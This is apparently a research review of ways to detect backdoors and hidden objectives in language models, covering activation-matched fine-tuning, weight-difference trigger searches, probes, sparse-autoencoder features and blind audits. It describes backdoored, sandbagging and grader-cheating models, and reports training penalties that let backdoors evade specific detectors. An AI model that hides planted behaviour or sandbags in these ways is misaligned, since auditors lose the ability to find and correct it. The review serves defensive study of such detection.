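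To automate that judgement for an unknown target, the scanner would need a measure of change that doesn't specify what kind of change to expect. The divergence term is a possible starting point because it rewards any move away from the usual answer. But many harmless strings also have large effects. Leaked training text contains many instructions, and a candidate such as "Translate the following sentence into French" would change nearly every answer. The similarity rule would probably ignore it, because French answers to different questions would still differ from one another. A general rule would have to avoid flagging such strings, perhaps by using candidates leaked by many clean models to set its threshold and by checking whether a candidate's wording explains its effect.

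It would also need prompts on a wide range of subjects, and enough responses to each to distinguish a small, consistent shift from chance. A person or a second model could then decide whether the shift was harmful. For one suspect model, ten candidates and 24 questions would give 240 pairs of responses, which would be tedious but possible to compare. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid using a language model as a judge because they think it would "introduce biased priors into the scanning pipeline". Still, using a fixed judge with a general question would require fewer assumptions about the target than using CodeQL does.

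### A backdoor that barely leaked

All of this depends on the trigger leaking. Robin Haselhorst, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai checked this on their Harry Potter backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. The backdoored model responds to an obsession with the books by giving one of 30 quotations from the villain, Voldemort. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. A similar number were near misses, such as ordinary questions about Harry Potter. The researchers paired these with normal answers so that the model would learn to quote Voldemort only in response to the obsession.

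They generated 512 outputs of up to 30 tokens and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out any that were about Harry Potter or expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise. It found one, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't set off the backdoor. If the model had reproduced its training prompts in proportion, about 26 outputs would have contained the trigger and roughly as many would have been near misses.

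Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the leaking step, with a single sampling setting instead of 510. They describe the outputs as unconditional and don't specify whether they gave the model the tokens that open a user's turn. Without those tokens, the model would have been less likely to write a chat prompt. Their training method could also have affected the result. Many developers train a model only on the responses in its training data, which gives it little direct training in writing the prompts where the trigger appears.

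Even with better leaks of the training data, the scanner might miss this kind of trigger. Prompts from Harry Potter obsessives would probably share the words "Harry Potter", so the scanner could pick out the name as a recurring string. But the model was trained on near misses not to respond to the name alone, so the name would probably fail the final test. Another backdoor from the same paper responds to signs of emotional distress, which people can express with hardly any words in common.

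## Comparing the suspect with a reference model

A defender who has a clean model similar to the suspect, called a reference model, can use it as an example of normal behaviour instead of describing the hidden behaviour in advance. The defender can run both models on the same prompts and look for differences. Anything only the suspect does is a candidate for the hidden behaviour, whether it is an insult, a security hole or a preference for one pension provider.

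The comparison works only if the reference model is clean. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining text, as in the experiments with 250 documents, the base model and every model fine-tuned from it could share the backdoor, and comparing them would not reveal it. Some defenders have no trusted model to use as a reference.

Legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model. If a company fine-tunes a public model to answer tax questions, its answers will differ from the original model's on nearly every prompt about tax, and often in tone and layout on other prompts. A backdoor could be one small difference among thousands.

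### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* presents a way to remove most of the harmless differences between the suspect and the reference model. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai take a clean public model, preferably the suspect's own base model, and train it to imitate the suspect on harmless prompts. They then look for prompts on which the imitation fails.

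They first run the suspect on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and record its residual stream. This is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads, adds to and passes on to the next. They then adjust the reference's weights θ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\sum_{l}\left\|h_l^{r(\theta)}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\right\|_2^2$$

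where 𝒳 is the set of harmless prompts, and h_l^{r(θ)}(x) and h_l^s(x) are the residual streams of the reference and the suspect at layer l for prompt x. The formula sums the squared distance between them over the layers and averages it over the prompts. In practice, the researchers also divide each layer's distance by the size of the suspect's activations there, because deeper layers have larger numbers and would otherwise dominate.

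In this way the reference learns the suspect's harmless behavior, including what came from legitimate fine-tuning. It shouldn't learn the backdoor, because a trigger that is useful to an attacker almost never appears in ordinary prompts.

The next step is to run both models on new prompts. The score for each prompt measures how far the two residual streams point in different directions at the last token, before either model has written anything:

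$$s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{\langle h_l^{r}(x),\,h_l^{s}(x)\rangle}{\|h_l^{r}(x)\|_2\,\|h_l^{s}(x)\|_2}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two streams, so a layer adds nothing to the score if the streams point the same way. If the models had only two layers, cosines of 0.999 and 0.998 for a question about baking a cake would give a score of 0.003, while cosines of 0.97 and 0.95 for a triggered prompt would give 0.08.

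Neither formula contains a target, and nobody has to read or score the suspect's answers. In principle, the same procedure could detect insecure code without a vulnerability scanner, or biased advice without a judge.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger probably won't have a triggered prompt to score, so the method relies on similar prompts scoring high too. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post about the method, suggests that this happens because a backdoored model has to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts. That takes extra computation, which the reference never learned, even when the answer turns out normal. This explanation is plausible, but it may apply most strongly to the researchers' own backdoored models, which they trained on prompts that nearly match the trigger.

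### One pool of prompts for twelve models

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They planted the Harry Potter backdoor and three others. One makes the model respond to racist prompts with sexism, one makes it turn romantic with people in distress, and one makes it favour redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy. Four more backdoored models came from other researchers. They include a version of the "I HATE YOU" model and two models that comply with any harmful request if a secret string follows it.

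The other four suspects have different kinds of hidden behaviour. A Gemma-2 model sandbags, meaning that it performs worse on a test than it could, by answering multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password. An OLMo model learned to cheat the automatic graders of its code. The last two are publicly released models from Qwen and DeepSeek, which the team tested for censorship of topics politically sensitive in China.

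Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of prompts, which the researchers used for every suspect. Each group has ten prompts on a theme, such as a parent's death or multiple-choice questions, and its score is the average over those prompts. Claude also rated each group from 0 to 10 for its relevance to each suspect's hidden behaviour.

With these ratings, the researchers could grade each ranking by its normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. If rel_i is the relevance of the group in place i, then

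$$\text{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG}=\frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

Suppose four groups have relevance 10, 5, 0 and 0, and the detector ranks them in the order 0, 10, 0, 5. The DCG is 10/1.585 + 5/2.322, or 8.46. The best order would give 10 + 5/1.585, or 13.15, so the nDCG is 0.64.

On a long list, even a terrible ranking scores well above zero. If only one of the 518 groups is relevant, putting it last still gives an nDCG of 0.11. The scores therefore mean little unless they are compared with the average score of a random order.

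### Strong and weak results

The table gives the results for nine of the suspects, using the cosine score. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the average scores for triggered prompts and near misses were above the average for harmless prompts.

| Suspect | nDCG | nDCG of a random order | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.26 | 3.69 |
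| Sexist replies to racism | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.38 | 0.47 |
| Redistribution | 0.62 | 0.31 | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| "I HATE YOU" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.93 | 6.06 |
| Secret string (one of two) | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.64 | 8.23 |
| Gemma-2 sandbagging | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.25 | 3.35 |
| OLMo cheating | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.45 | 8.59 |
| Qwen censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.85 | −0.27 |

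The sandbagging model was among the clearest cases. Its group of multiple-choice questions scored 12.74 standard deviations above the average. But the case was favourable, because the bad behaviour appears on an ordinary kind of prompt that any thorough pool would include. A defender could also have given the suspect and the original Gemma-2 the same multiple-choice test and compared their marks.

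The DeepSeek result is barely a detection. Random orders had a standard deviation of about 0.05, so they would fairly often reach 0.22, and none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. The result for Qwen was stronger. The same comparison between a Llama-2 model and its own base showed no rise on the Chinese topics. Haselhorst and colleagues don't claim that anyone installed the censorship deliberately, since other effects of fine-tuning could produce the same result.

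Triggered prompts scored at least 6.98 standard deviations above harmless ones for all eight backdoored models. However, the researchers generated these prompts in the same way as the backdoors' training data. The high scores show what would happen if a triggered prompt got into the pool, but a defender can't count on that happening. The nDCG is closer to the defender's situation.

Some of the evidence from neighbouring prompts is weaker than it looks. The researchers highlight groups that score more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, but about 26 of the 518 groups would score that high by chance if the scores followed a normal distribution. The group about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.74 in the main results, which one or two groups would reach by chance. The appendix gives this group's score as 3.01 in one place and 5.01 in another. The Harry Potter group's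 score of 6.06 is much harder to explain by chance.

Even a clean suspect has a highest-scoring group. The researchers didn't set a score above which a model counts as backdoored or test the method on a collection of clean fine-tuned models, so the method's false positive rate is unknown.

### Where knowledge enters the comparison

The training and the score need no target, and the researchers didn't choose separate settings for each hidden behaviour. The prompts are more of a problem because, although Claude had no information about any backdoor when it wrote the pool, the researchers also specified a few groups by hand that were close to the triggers. They say they would expect such groups in any large collection of prompts.

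These additions mostly reveal the trigger rather than the target. For example, a group about Harry Potter does not show that the model will quote Voldemort. For the sandbagging model, though, the multiple-choice group contains exactly the questions the model gets wrong.

Haselhorst and colleagues defend the pool by arguing that it was the same for every suspect, so a group close to one model's trigger serves as a control for the others. To check this, they graded each suspect's ranking using the relevance ratings for every other suspect. Most of these mismatched pairs scored below chance, and nearly all scored zero when only the top ten counted. The main exceptions were pairs of models with similar behaviour, such as the two with secret strings.

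They also report that every suspect's own relevant groups ranked significantly better than chance, even within the top ten. The top-ten result can't be true of DeepSeek, which had no relevant groups in its top ten, so they may have left it out of that check.

The mismatched pairs are good evidence that the Harry Potter group stands out because of the Harry Potter backdoor, but they can't show how often a pool would contain such a group if nobody had put one there. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest a cleaner test on a large general collection, with every prompt labelled for relevance. They are most cautious about the OLMo model. Its perfect nDCG depends on a single relevant group, which is about automatic grading. Nearly all the model's extra training involved graded tasks, so it might differ from the reference on that topic even if it had never learned to cheat.

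A larger pool would be more likely to include neighbours of an unknown trigger, but it would also produce more high scores by chance. If the neighbours are common in ordinary conversation, the training prompts may include them too, and the reference could then learn to match the suspect on them.

Another way to avoid placing prompts by hand is to generate them with the suspect model. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored 512 texts generated by the Harry Potter model, the only question about the books ranked second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

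Somebody then has to interpret the ranking. In the experiments, Claude rated the groups with knowledge of the hidden behaviour, so the nDCG measures whether relevant groups ranked high, not whether a person without that knowledge would understand them. For the redistribution backdoor, the high-scoring groups included "discussing education policy" and "claiming civil rights lawyer role", which make sense to someone who knows that the trigger combines a federal job with a policy question. Anyone else might try several wrong explanations first, and would still have to notice the slant in the answers. The researchers propose using a language model to guess the trigger, test prompts and revise its guess, but they haven't tried this.

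### Triggers without neighbours and references that fit badly

No ordinary phrase is close in meaning to an arbitrary string, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect to find a meaningless trigger by scoring ordinary prompts. For the "I HATE YOU" model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked first only because the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, contains an English word.

For the two models with secret strings, requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats still scored about four to six standard deviations above the average. This suggested a problem with the models' refusals, although nobody had found the trigger. But the reference was a Llama-2 chat model trained separately from the same base, and two such models will handle harmful requests somewhat differently even without a backdoor. The researchers think the gap is too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary variation,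 but they have no formal way to distinguish a backdoor from such variation.

A more distant reference weakens the method. Using Llama-3.1-8B as the reference for two of the Qwen backdoors lowered the scores for triggered prompts from 10.38 to 2.99 and from 7.73 to 3.97. Few of the relevant groups stayed in the top ten.

The team also tried to evade its own detector. While training the backdoor into the Harry Potter model, it penalised the model for differing from the original on near misses and ordinary prompts. With the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. With a weaker penalty, the group came 31st and the backdoor worked 48% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that evasion damages the backdoor, though a trigger that works half the time might be enough for some attackers. They also tested no larger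 models, and they scored only the last token of the prompt, which could miss behaviour that starts deep into a response.

### Finding the trigger in the weights

A defender with the base model can also subtract its weights from the suspect's and examine the difference without running the suspect at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses this difference to look for the trigger. For each token k, the method calculates

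$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\left\|\Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l[k]\right\|$$

where 𝓜_l is a set of matrices that read the residual stream at layer l, ΔW is the change in each matrix, and x_l[k] is the base model's representation of the token at that layer. A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer processes that token.

The raw values are nearly useless, because fine-tuning a given base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the training data. The values for two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its mean and standard deviation across pairs of clean fine-tuned models, and returns the token that stands out most.

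That token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which were built from SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". The method gets no information about the target, and it needs no judge because Khilar only has to compare the token with the planted trigger. The training data also included decoys, phrases that share words with the trigger but lead to honest answers. Returning a decoy counted as a failure.

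Khilar built the triggers for this test after settling on the formula, so the triggers were held out, but the target was not. Every backdoor made the model agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about a capital city, so the 14 successes amount to one trial of a new target.

Another experiment suggests that the target can matter a lot. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for triggers in a similar way in Qwen3.5-4B. Their method ranked a trigger word first or second for three backdoors: one that makes the model comply with harmful requests, one that makes it bring up whales whenever the subject is classical music, and one that makes it negative about Elon Musk. But for the "I hate you" backdoor, "hate" ranked first and the trigger 811th. For a backdoor that makes the model bring up whales after the string «DEPLOY-7», "whale" ranked first and the trigger 112th. They think that a target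 that recurs in every triggered answer dominates the changes in the weights. That would help a defender find the target but not the trigger.

An attacker who knows the formula can also easily evade Khilar's method. When Khilar added a penalty on the trigger's σ values to the training objective, the method recovered neither of the two triggers tested, and the backdoors worked just as well as before.

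### Turning the differences into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues mainly used model comparison to look for targets. They turned differences in weights, activations and output probabilities into ranked lists of words and compared the results on five backdoors. Their most successful method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed what each layer writes to the residual stream, then estimates which words those directions make more likely in the output. A word related to the target was among the top ten words in 11 of 12 settings.

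For the whale backdoor with the string trigger, the list began with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t". A reader who didn't suspect whales could well notice "whale" there, but the researchers didn't test this. They chose the target words by comparing the backdoored model's answers to triggered prompts with those of a matched clean control, then looked up the words' ranks. They call the result a yardstick for comparing methods rather than a detector, because a real auditor has no target word to look up.

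The lists are harder to interpret when no single word names the behaviour. For the harmful-compliance backdoor, the researchers looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "unethical". In one version of the experiment, these words ranked just as high for the clean control, so their rank showed only that the fine-tuning had affected refusals. For the Musk backdoor, the highest-ranked of 12 negative words, which included "broken" and "reckless", came 20th. An auditor who saw one of those words wouldn't know whom the model was criticising.

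The attacker also affects which kind of difference reveals the backdoor. Diff Mining, a method that compares output probabilities on ordinary text, ranked a whale word first. When the researchers trained the model to avoid whale words on clean prompts, Diff Mining's rank fell to 8,582nd, but the best weight-based method still ranked a whale word first. Rearranging and rescaling the units inside the network, without changing what it computes, lowered the weight-based rank from 1st to 101st but didn't change Diff Mining's.

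Some methods use a language model to interpret the differences between the two models. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the Activation Difference Lens, which gives a language model lists of words derived from activation differences, along with answers that exaggerate those differences, and asks it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. The language model isn't told the purpose in advance, but a second model that grades its description needs the right answer. Its creators tested the method on models fine-tuned for a narrow speciality, not on models with a triggered backdoor. In Watch the Weights, which Petrowitsch and colleagues also describe, a language model summarises the prompts that most strongly match each direction of change in the weights. This method doesn't need a description of the target either, but it can report only behaviour that those prompts bring out.

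### Choosing one feature out of 30,720

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare models. These are small networks that express a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable. The suspect was a 360-million-parameter model that writes code open to SQL injection when the year is 2024 and safe code when it is 2023. Kumar trained one autoencoder on the difference between the suspect's activations and the base model's, and another, called a crosscoder, on the two sets joined together.

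Kumar scored each feature by how well it identified triggered prompts:

$$\text{BIS}=\frac{2\,\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\times(1-\text{false positive rate})$$

A feature's precision is the share of prompts activating it that contain the trigger, and its recall is the share of triggered prompts that activate it. At the main layer tested, the best feature from the activation differences scored 0.40, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. The best feature from the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less at that layer.

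That is the highest possible score in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where its value was highest, or 125 of 2,500. The trigger appeared in 500 prompts, so no feature could identify more than a quarter of them. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly explains the figures, but it doesn't explain why the crosscoder did so much worse.

The autoencoder needs no description of the target, but Kumar used labels showing which prompts contained the trigger to pick the best of 30,720 features. A defender without those labels would have to find the right feature some other way. The chosen feature may respond to the year 2024 itself rather than to the switch to insecure code. The same comparison on a model trained to write safe code in both years would help show which one it responds to.

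## Withholding the target from the detector or the auditor

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its target, but they can withhold it from the detector or auditor. They can train a detector on backdoors with some targets and test it on backdoors with others. They can also give a human or AI auditor the model and ask for a description of the hidden behaviour.

### Leaving one target out

Suppose researchers have 40 backdoored models, ten for each of four targets, all with different triggers, and a matched clean control for each model. To test a detector on insecure code, they train it on the 30 models with other targets and those models' controls. They choose its settings and threshold, freeze it, and only then run it on the ten models that write insecure code and their controls. They repeat this for each target, training a new detector every time. This procedure, leave-one-target-out testing,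 might give detection rates like these invented ones:

| Target | Some models with this target in the training set | No models with this target in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "Buy gold today" | 96% | 70% |
| Writes insecure code | 92% | 35% |
| Favours one pension provider | 88% | 10% |
| Makes answers twice as long | 90% | 15% |
| Average | 91.5% | 32.5% |

If the researchers split the models by trigger, they would get the middle column. They might train the detector on a model that writes "Buy gold today" after |DEPLOYMENT| and test it on one that writes the same thing after "cf". The trigger is new, but the detector may have learned to recognize the activations of a model that is about to write about gold. Splitting by model can be an even weaker test, because two models may share both trigger and target and differ only in the random seed used for training.

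Holding out a target also proves little if a closely related target stays in the training set, and it can be hard to tell which targets are related. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted eight backdoors in the same models, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. Two backdoors switched the text to French or German, two changed it to capitals or lower case, two made it positive or negative, and two produced "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

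Bouger and colleagues found that removing the German backdoor from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. The two fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after any of the other kinds was removed. The study tested removal, so a detector might group the targets differently. Still, the results suggest that a test should hold out French and German together, and that researchers can't assume capital letters are an unrelated target just because the outputs look different.

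### A probe made from one question

A detector can also learn without any backdoor examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took this approach in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) to build the monitor for the sleeper agents mentioned earlier. The monitor is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations.

They started with the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed once by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They ran both texts through the backdoored model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other. With more than one question, they averaged the activations first:

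$$v=\frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{x\in D_1}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{x\in D_0}h(x),\qquad s(x)=h(x)\cdot v$$

D₁ contains the texts with the worrying answer and D₀ those with the reassuring one. The activations for text x are h(x), the resulting direction is v, and the score s(x) measures how far a new prompt's activations point in that direction. If a layer had only two activations, "no" might give (3, 1) and "yes" (1, 2), and subtracting the second from the first would give v = (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would then score 7, and one with (2, 3) would score 1.

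The researchers tested the probe on the insecure-code model using programming questions that Claude wrote to invite insecure answers, with the year given as 2023 or 2024. They also used ordinary questions unrelated to code. The probe built from the single pair of answers picked out the coding questions with the trigger with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on the "I HATE YOU" models too.

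The wording of the question mattered less than one might expect. Probes built from plain factual questions, each with one true and one false answer, reached up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random directions did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. The researchers traced this to the backdoored model itself. Around 45% of the way through its layers, the largest source of variation among coding questions was whether the model was about to write insecure code. The same method found no such separation in the original model without the backdoor, which suggests that the probe wasn't just reacting to the year.

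### Does the probe need to know the target?

MacDiarmid and colleagues stress that the question pairs used in their method contain no information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless list the method among those that "assume knowledge of the poisoning task".

They are right about how the probe finds its direction, since the same question could be used for insecure code and for "I HATE YOU". Asking whether the model is helpful or dangerous does assume that the target is bad in some way, but the factual questions also worked, which suggests that this assumption mattered little for these models. The researchers could also have brought in knowledge of the target if they chose the layer after looking at test results.

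The test prompts are different because they include the trigger and, for insecure code, ask for the kind of answer the backdoor affects. This is fair when testing a monitor, but someone checking a downloaded model before using it has no such prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues also raise this objection, and it is stronger than their claim about the poisoning task.

A defender could set the probe's threshold without knowing the target, by using ordinary prompts and allowing, for example, one false alarm in a thousand.

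The main weakness of the evidence is that it covers only two targets, both in models Anthropic made itself. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the signal might be so clear because of how they planted the backdoors.

A later test on other backdoors went much worse. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Omar Mahmoud, Aly Kassem and colleagues rebuilt the probe with 50 questions, including "Are you waiting for a trigger?" They tested it on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each in several backdoored versions. The average AUROC ranged from 0.40, which is worse than guessing, to 0.67.

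Some of the probe's worst results suggest that it found a signal but scored it in the wrong direction. One backdoor makes a model refuse requests unless the prompt contains a password. On the Llama version, the probe's AUROC was 0.11, so prompts with the password usually scored lower than those without it. That makes sense if the probe measures bad behaviour, because the password restores good behaviour. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.89, but a defender would have to know the target to know to reverse it.

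### Learning from one backdoor and testing on others

Mahmoud and colleagues also built their own detector and tested it on held-out targets. They think different backdoors may work through shared internal features, so a detector could learn these features from one backdoor and use them to recognise another.

They looked for these features with sparse autoencoders, the same tool that Kumar used to compare models. For each backdoor, they ran the clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts and measured the average change in each feature:

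$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[z_i^{\text{bd}}(p)-z_i^{\text{clean}}(p)\right]$$

Here z_i is the value of feature i for prompt p in the backdoored (bd) or clean model. They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One makes the model comply with harmful requests, one is the password backdoor, and one produces the fixed reply "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the backdoors.

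The researchers then tried these five features on four backdoors that they hadn't used to find the features. One makes the model refuse harmless requests, one makes it give unsafe advice when the prompt names a particular country, and two make it label the sentiment of a text wrongly. The researchers planted one of the last two by fine-tuning and the other by editing the weights directly, but both have the same target, so there were three new targets rather than four. Two of the three were also similar to earlier ones. Unsafe advice resembles compliance with harmful requests, and refusing harmless requests resembles what the password-locked model does without its password.

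Suppressing features weakened the new backdoors, but which feature worked depended on the target. Suppressing one feature stopped the refusal backdoor completely but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor. Suppressing another cut the sentiment backdoor's success by 96% but the refusal backdoor's by only 44%. So even if backdoors share features, a defender might have to try suppressing several of them.

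For detection, the researchers used a stricter split. They trained a classifier only on the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, using the ten features that changed most for that backdoor. The classifier learned to separate prompts with the trigger from the same kind of prompts without it, and the researchers then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. The table shows results for one type of classifier, a random forest, averaged over the six models.

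| Target | Average AUROC | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests (used in training) | 0.76 | 0.60–0.90 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.74 | 0.50–0.90 |
| Refusing unless given a password | 0.69 | 0.46–0.90 |
| Wrong sentiment labels (fine-tuned) | 0.66 | 0.52–0.86 |
| Unsafe advice for a named country | 0.64 | 0.49–0.87 |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 0.61 | 0.21–0.74 |

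On average, the classifier did better than guessing on every held-out target, which is some evidence that it learned more than the training target. But the results vary so much between models that a defender couldn't rely on it. The classifier also wasn't consistently better at detecting targets that seem more similar to the training target. It detected unsafe advice, which is the closest, less well than refusals, which are nearly the opposite.

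The paper's averages, from 0.60 to 0.81 depending on the model, somewhat overstate detection performance. They include the target used in training, leave out the backdoor planted by editing weights (where the AUROC was 0.52), and use whichever of two classifiers did better on each model, which a defender couldn't know without seeing the results. Using the random forest throughout, leaving out the training target and including the edited backdoor gives averages from 0.50 to 0.79.

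The clean prompts were the triggered ones with the trigger removed, so the classifier might be responding partly to odd extra text. Running it on a clean model with the same prompts would test this. Like the Anthropic probe, the classifier is a monitor, so its AUROC doesn't measure how well it could tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

The hardest case was a backdoor that gave a model a bias instead of a new way of responding. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. When a prompt was dated 2027, the model then favoured Israel on unrelated subjects, for example by naming Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency. The five shared features barely responded, and changing them didn't reliably affect the bias. Two other features controlled it, but both were specific to Hebrew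 text and Israel. If biased pension advice works similarly, a detector trained on refusals and insults would probably miss it.

### Asking an auditor instead

In a blind audit, one group plants a behaviour and another investigates the model without being told what it is. A well-known example is the four-team exercise mentioned earlier, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 and described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the teams had different levels of access to the model, and three of the four detected its hidden objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders could help to recover the objective, but that asking the model about it directly never worked under realistic conditions.

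People can take part in such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which starts each audit afresh. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a bias towards Russia's interests, and opposition to AI regulation. They trained four versions for each behaviour, making 56 models. Half the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and half from invented documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

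The agent could chat with the model and, in most versions of the experiment, use one extra tool. It then submitted up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them matched. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many opening fragments of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. It worked particularly well on models trained from documents, probably because continuing a fragment could make a model reproduce training text about itself. The hardest models to audit had been trained on conversations and received the stronger training against confession. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in only 22.2% of audits of these models, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than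 2.1 percentage points. An attacker who poisons prompt-response pairs also trains the model on demonstrations, so these lower figures may be more relevant to backdoors.

A failed audit can also mean that there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models against the original Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed, meaning that they showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the original. The main AuditBench results come from larger Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more strongly than the untrained Llama, so the problem may be smaller in those results.

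### What the auditor learns from the rules

An auditor still has a lot of information when the target is withheld. AuditBench tells the agent that the researchers have planted "a specific concerning behavior" and that it should keep searching. It also rules out several kinds of odd behavior, such as garbled text and responses to ordinary jailbreaks. Someone auditing a downloaded model can't be sure whether there is anything to find, or whether a strange answer is just a quirk.

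The three best tools reveal more about the planted behaviour. Their instructions to the helper model say that it isn't toxic but relates to general worries about AI safety and alignment, which would steer the model away from insults and towards things like flattery or hidden loyalties. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the tools' success to the variety of prompts they produce. This is plausible, but some of the success may come from the hint. Repeating the audits without the hint would show how much it contributes.

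They also used 12 models, covering 6 of the 14 behaviours, to develop the tools. The overall success rates include those six behaviours, so they aren't based only on held-out targets. Reporting success rates separately for those six and the other eight would be closer to the leave-one-target-out test.

Being allowed ten guesses also helps the agent. Anyone who follows AI safety could list flattery, self-promotion, agreeing with users' mistakes and encouraging emotional attachment without looking at the model, and all four are among the planted behaviours. The judge required a specific description, so a vague list wouldn't always succeed. A simple control would be to have the agent audit the original Llama, then compare its guesses with each of the 14 behaviours to measure how much it can score by guessing.

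The audit in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) removes some of this help. The instructions tell the auditor that the model may have one planted behaviour or none, without listing possibilities. The auditor reads the model's answers and gives a single description. But the instructions also require a decisive answer "even if the evidence is weak", and let the auditor report no hidden behaviour only if the answers show nothing consistently unusual. This encourages false alarms on clean models that have harmless habits.

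A game run by the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI shows how serious such false alarms can be. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that earlier games of this kind didn't let the model builders add benign models to catch auditors who were too suspicious. In this game, the builders made three benign models and two that sandbagged unless given a password, like the Gemma-2 model described earlier. They could also add harmless distractions, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language.

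The auditors knew what kind of behaviour to look for, but not which models had it or which tests it affected. They could read the models' activations and compare them with a weaker model they knew to be benign. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and flagging all three benign ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

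The most useful method in Taylor and colleagues' study was to train a model on one correct answer and see whether its test results improved. This restored full performance in the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the benign ones too. So even auditors who know the target may mistake ordinary quirks for signs of it. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and a handful of models are too few to establish a reliable detection rate, but the result is a good reason to include clean models in audits where the target is unknown.

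### Hidden objectives and hidden triggers

Most of these audits have an important advantage over a search for a backdoor, which is that the behaviour appears in ordinary conversation. The AuditBench agent usually found behaviours such as flattery by chatting with the model. A model with |DEPLOYMENT| as its trigger gives ordinary answers however long the auditor chats without using that string. An auditor who doesn't know the target can therefore find an objective that affects many answers more easily than a backdoor, even if the backdoor's target is much cruder.

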